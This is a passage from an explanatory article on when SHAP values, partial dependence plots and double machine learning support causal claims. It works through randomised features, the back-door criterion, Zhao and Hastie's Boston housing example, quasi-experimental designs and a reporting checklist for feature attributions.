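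This holds for any number of independently randomised features. Let $S$ be a set of features that does not include feature $i$, and average over all the cases in which feature $i$ equals $a$. The features in $S$ have their usual distribution in these cases, because they are independent of feature $i$. The average of $v(S)$ is therefore the overall average prediction, $E[f(X)]$. The average of $v(S \cup \{i\})$ is $E[f(a, X_{-i})]$, the average prediction when feature $i$ is set to $a$ and the other features, $X_{-i}$, vary as usual. The difference between these two averages is the same for every $S$, and Shapley's weights add up to 1, so

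$$E\bigl[\phi_i(X) \mid X_i = a\bigr] = E\bigl[f(a, X_{-i})\bigr] - E\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

If the model is also accurate, so that $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, random assignment makes the right-hand side equal to

$$E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_i = a)\bigr] - E[Y]$$

So the mean SHAP value at each level of a feature is the average outcome if the feature were set to that level, minus the average outcome in the experiment. The simplest case is the formula for linear models with independent features, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) also proves. Freiesleben and colleagues state the general idea, without the formula, that a causal interpretation of the model carries over to the data when the features are causally independent and cause the outcome.

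The result applies to averages at each level, not to smaller groups. Among graded talks, the SHAP values for large and small audiences differ by 25, but the true effect is 30. Among ungraded talks, the SHAP values differ by 15, but the true effect is 10. Shapley's formula assigns half of the interaction to audience size and half to grading, so the SHAP values understate how much the effect of one depends on the other.

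The bar shows the mean absolute SHAP value, which also differs from the effect. Here it is 10, half the effect. If only one description in ten mentioned a large audience, the bar would shrink to 3.6, but the difference between the mean SHAP values of descriptions that mention one and those that don't would still be 20.

If the researcher excludes unrealistic combinations, such as a graded talk to a small audience, the features are no longer independent. The participants' own characteristics, such as age and income, are not randomised, so their SHAP values have no causal interpretation. Including these characteristics in the model doesn't spoil the result for audience size under conditional SHAP, but it can under marginal SHAP if the effect of audience size depends on a combination of correlated characteristics. The researcher should leave out of the model anything that the description could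 have changed, such as how tense participants felt while reading it.

With randomised data, however, a researcher can subtract the average rating for small audiences from the average for large ones. The difference estimates the same effect without a model and has an ordinary standard error, while a regularised model may shrink the estimate towards zero. SHAP plots are more useful for exploring an experiment with many features, some of which may have curved effects. Either method estimates how a description affects a rating, which may differ from how a real audience affects a speaker.

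### Features that are independent without an experiment

The randomised-feature result explains why SHAP worked for the economy in the subscription-renewal simulation. The economy was independent of the other features and of the hidden variables, so it was effectively randomised. Dillon and colleagues note that the variables researchers care about are rarely this independent unless the data include an experiment.

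They suggest checking the first part with a diagram that groups features carrying similar information about the outcome. The SHAP package can add this diagram to a bar plot. The economy joined the other features only at the last stage of the grouping, as expected for an independent feature. The diagram cannot show a hidden confounder, so discounts and bug reports also looked fairly independent of the other measured features.

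Researchers can also set inputs directly when the system they study is a computer program, such as a climate simulator or an AI system that screens job applicants. They can draw the inputs independently at random and run the program on each combination. Applying SHAP directly to the program avoids modelling error, and the mean SHAP values then give the program's average response to each input. If researchers instead apply SHAP to a simpler model fitted to the program's output, that model has to be accurate.

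These are causal findings about the program. A finding about a climate simulator applies to the climate only as far as the simulator represents the climate correctly, which is again Sullivan's question about the link. For a screening system, the finding may be what an auditor needs, because the audit is about the system's decisions, but it would not show which qualities make someone good at the job.

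### Partial dependence in observational data

Without randomisation, a researcher may be able to estimate a causal effect with a partial dependence plot. The researcher sets one feature to the same value for everyone, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the model's predictions and repeats this for other values. The plot shows $E[f(a, X_{-i})]$, the first term in the randomised-feature result. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows that this equals a constant plus the feature's main effect, the part of the model's output that depends on that feature alone.

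In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out that this formula is the same as Pearl's formula for removing confounding. In the hotel example, with a model that uses season and temperature, partial dependence averages the model's predictions over the seasons, weighting each season by its share of the whole year, so it correctly shows no effect of temperature. Conditional partial dependence weights each season by its share of the warm days or of the cold days, so it shows the association instead. Both use the same model, and which average to use depends on the question.

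The plot has a causal interpretation only if the model predicts well and the other features satisfy what Pearl called the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- None of the other features is a direct or indirect effect of the feature being studied.
- The other features block every back-door path, which is a path in the causal graph that connects the feature to the outcome and starts with an arrow into the feature.

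Adjusting for a confounder, which means holding it fixed, blocks the path through it. A collider already blocks the path through it unless the analyst adjusts for it or one of its effects. In one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs, the same variable is a confounder on one path and a collider on another. Adjusting for that variable alone blocks the first path but opens the second, so the analyst must also adjust for another variable.

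Zhao and Hastie apply this to the effect of air pollution on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other features and that these features block all the back-door paths. Their plots, based on three types of model, suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding.

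Their first assumption is questionable because pollution may drive richer people away, raising the share of lower-class residents, which is one of the other features. If so, the plot would leave out the part of pollution's effect that works through who lives in an area. Zhao and Hastie acknowledge that their assumptions are subjective judgements, and this example shows how much depends on them even when the subject is familiar.

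If the model has no interactions, a plot of marginal SHAP values against a feature has the same shape as the partial dependence plot, even when features are correlated, so it can support the same causal claim under the same conditions. If the model has interactions and the features are correlated, the mean SHAP values at each level of the feature may not match the partial dependence plot, and using partial dependence directly is better.

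The conditions also have to hold separately for each feature. Carriero and colleagues observe that the assumptions behind a causal estimate are usually met for at most one variable in a model. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect, and reading every row of a beeswarm plot causally is the same mistake.

### Double machine learning, step by step

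Double machine learning estimates the effect of one chosen feature and uses flexible models to adjust for its confounders. Dillon and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from its possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and use what is left of the feature to predict what is left of the outcome.

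If $T$ is the feature, $W$ stands for the confounders, and $\hat g(W)$ and $\hat m(W)$ are the predictions of the feature and the outcome, the slope in the third step is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum \bigl(T - \hat g(W)\bigr)\bigl(Y - \hat m(W)\bigr)}{\sum \bigl(T - \hat g(W)\bigr)^2}$$

In the hotel example, let $T$ be 1 on warm days and 0 on cold days. The first model predicts $T$ to be 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter, so a warm summer day has 0.2 left over. The second model predicts 90% occupancy in summer and 50% in winter, which is exactly right every day, so nothing is left over. The slope is therefore zero, which is the true effect of temperature on occupancy.

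In the renewal simulation, where the data included both confounders of ad spend, double machine learning gave no evidence that ad spend affected renewal (P = 0.85).

This was the right answer, but a high P-value does not show that an effect is zero. The simulation's equations imply that ad spend has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which would fall to about 0.014 if the first model removed all the variation explained by usage and the last upgrade. A company with such data would learn little about whether extra advertising works, because it has spent nearly the same amount on similar customers. The estimate's confidence interval would be more informative than the P-value.

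The method failed on discounts because it could not adjust for the customer's need for the product, which was not recorded. It estimated a large negative effect, with the same wrong sign as the SHAP values.

As with SHAP, an analyst who wants a feature's total effect must leave out its mediators, such as the interactions variable when the feature is sales calls. Adjusting for a variable that affects the feature but isn't a confounder doesn't bias the estimate, though it makes real effects harder to detect.

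### When a confounder is hidden

If nobody has measured a confounder or something closely related to it, Dillon and colleagues recommend finding or creating some randomness in the feature. The company could offer discounts at random, which would break the link between discounts and need. If a full experiment is impossible, they suggest three designs that make use of partial randomness:

- In an instrumental variable design, the company cannot assign a treatment but can encourage it at random, for example by e-mailing some customers about a new product feature. The e-mail must affect renewal only by getting people to use that product feature.
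- A difference-in-differences design is possible when a company introduces a change to some groups before others. It compares how the groups' outcomes change over time, and assumes that they would have changed in parallel otherwise.
- A regression discontinuity design uses a sharp cut-off, for example if only customers with revenue above $5,000 a month qualify for a programme. Customers just above and just below the line should otherwise be very similar.

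SHAP can be useful after a causal analysis. Many causal inference packages include it, and an analyst can apply it to a model of the estimated effect instead of the outcome, to see which customers the model expects to respond most to a discount. The estimate of the effect comes from the causal design, and SHAP describes how that estimate varies between customers. It doesn't show that changing a customer's characteristics would change their response.

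### From a ranking to an experiment

Carriero and colleagues consider generating hypotheses a legitimate reason to explain a model. Researchers can then design an experiment in which rival hypotheses predict different results. In the earlier example of late-evening phone use, the rival hypotheses were that the light keeps people awake and that the content does.

Researchers could set the brightness of each participant's phone and choose what the participant watches, each at random, and then record when the participant falls asleep. In simple form, the two hypotheses predict:

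| Phone use before bed | If light delays sleep | If exciting content delays sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Bright screen, exciting video | Late | Late |
| Dim screen, exciting video | Early | Late |
| Bright screen, dull video | Late | Early |
| Dim screen, dull video | Early | Early |

In observational data, most people might fall into the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. The experiment puts people in the two middle rows, where the predictions differ. It also assigns the features independently, so the randomised-feature result would apply to a model trained on its data. If light and content both matter, sleep should come latest in the first row.

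Evidence that light delays sleep would not show how it does so. To test whether it acts through the eyes' response to blue light, researchers could give some participants glasses that block blue light and others similar-looking glasses that don't. If it does, sleep should improve only with the glasses that block blue light.

Sullivan discusses a model that took much longer to test. In the 1970s, Thomas Schelling simulated a neighbourhood with two types of resident, who moved if more than 70% of their neighbours were of the other type. The neighbourhood became segregated although every resident was content to be in a local minority. This showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did so in any real city. Researchers tested the idea only years later, and found limited evidence that such preferences are one cause of actual segregation.

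A SHAP ranking is further from an explanation than Schelling's model was, because it includes no steps that could lead to the outcome. Researchers have to supply those steps and should test the resulting hypothesis on new data, preferably after writing down which result would count against it. For hypotheses from the disease-prediction network, Sullivan suggests further statistical models, longitudinal studies and clinical trials. Of these, trials give the best evidence about causes, but they aren't always possible.

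### Reporting the analysis and wording the claim

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature attributions. It covers the following:

1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the values are grouped or transformed for display
3. the baseline or background data
4. the value function
5. how the calculation samples the sets of features
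6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. approximation error and random seeds
8. a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned
9. a measure of how well they match the model's behaviour, and a measure of their stability
10. known problems that could affect the results

A study can report most of this in a few lines. In one example, the report on a credit-risk model gives the number of features (14), the SHAP method (marginal, calculated exactly with 1,000 background cases), and the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio (0.71).

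One way to do the eighth check is to retrain the model on shuffled outcomes. The retrained model's bars show roughly how long a bar can be when no feature is related to the outcome.

Completing the ten-item checklist makes an attribution reproducible, but researchers could still draw an unsupported conclusion about the world from it. Researchers who make a claim about the process should also describe the population, how people entered the sample, when and how each feature was measured, and how well the model predicts for new people. For a causal claim, they should name the feature whose effect they estimate, give the assumed causal graph, and justify each adjustment.

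The wording should then match the evidence. For the example of body weight and sleep, with invented results:

| Evidence | Wording it can support |
|---|---|
| Averaged SHAP values | "The model's predictions of sleep depended more on weight than on age in this sample." |
| Conditional partial dependence with a confidence interval | "In this population, heavier people slept less on average." |
| An adjusted estimate with a stated causal graph | "If we have measured all the confounders, losing 10 kg would add an estimated 20 minutes of sleep." |
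| A randomised trial of a weight-loss programme | "Offering the programme increased sleep by an average of 15 minutes among participants." |
| A trial of a device that keeps the airway open | "The device restored sleep, which supports the view that a narrowed airway was disturbing it." |

Sarpong and Commey also warn against a mistake that concerns only the model, which is to read a SHAP value as the change in the prediction if the feature rose by one unit. A man whose weight has a SHAP value of −0.4 hours might think that gaining a kilogram would lower his predicted sleep by 0.4 hours. An axis label such as "contribution to predicted sleep, compared with the sample average (hours)" would make that mistake less likely than one that calls the value an "impact".
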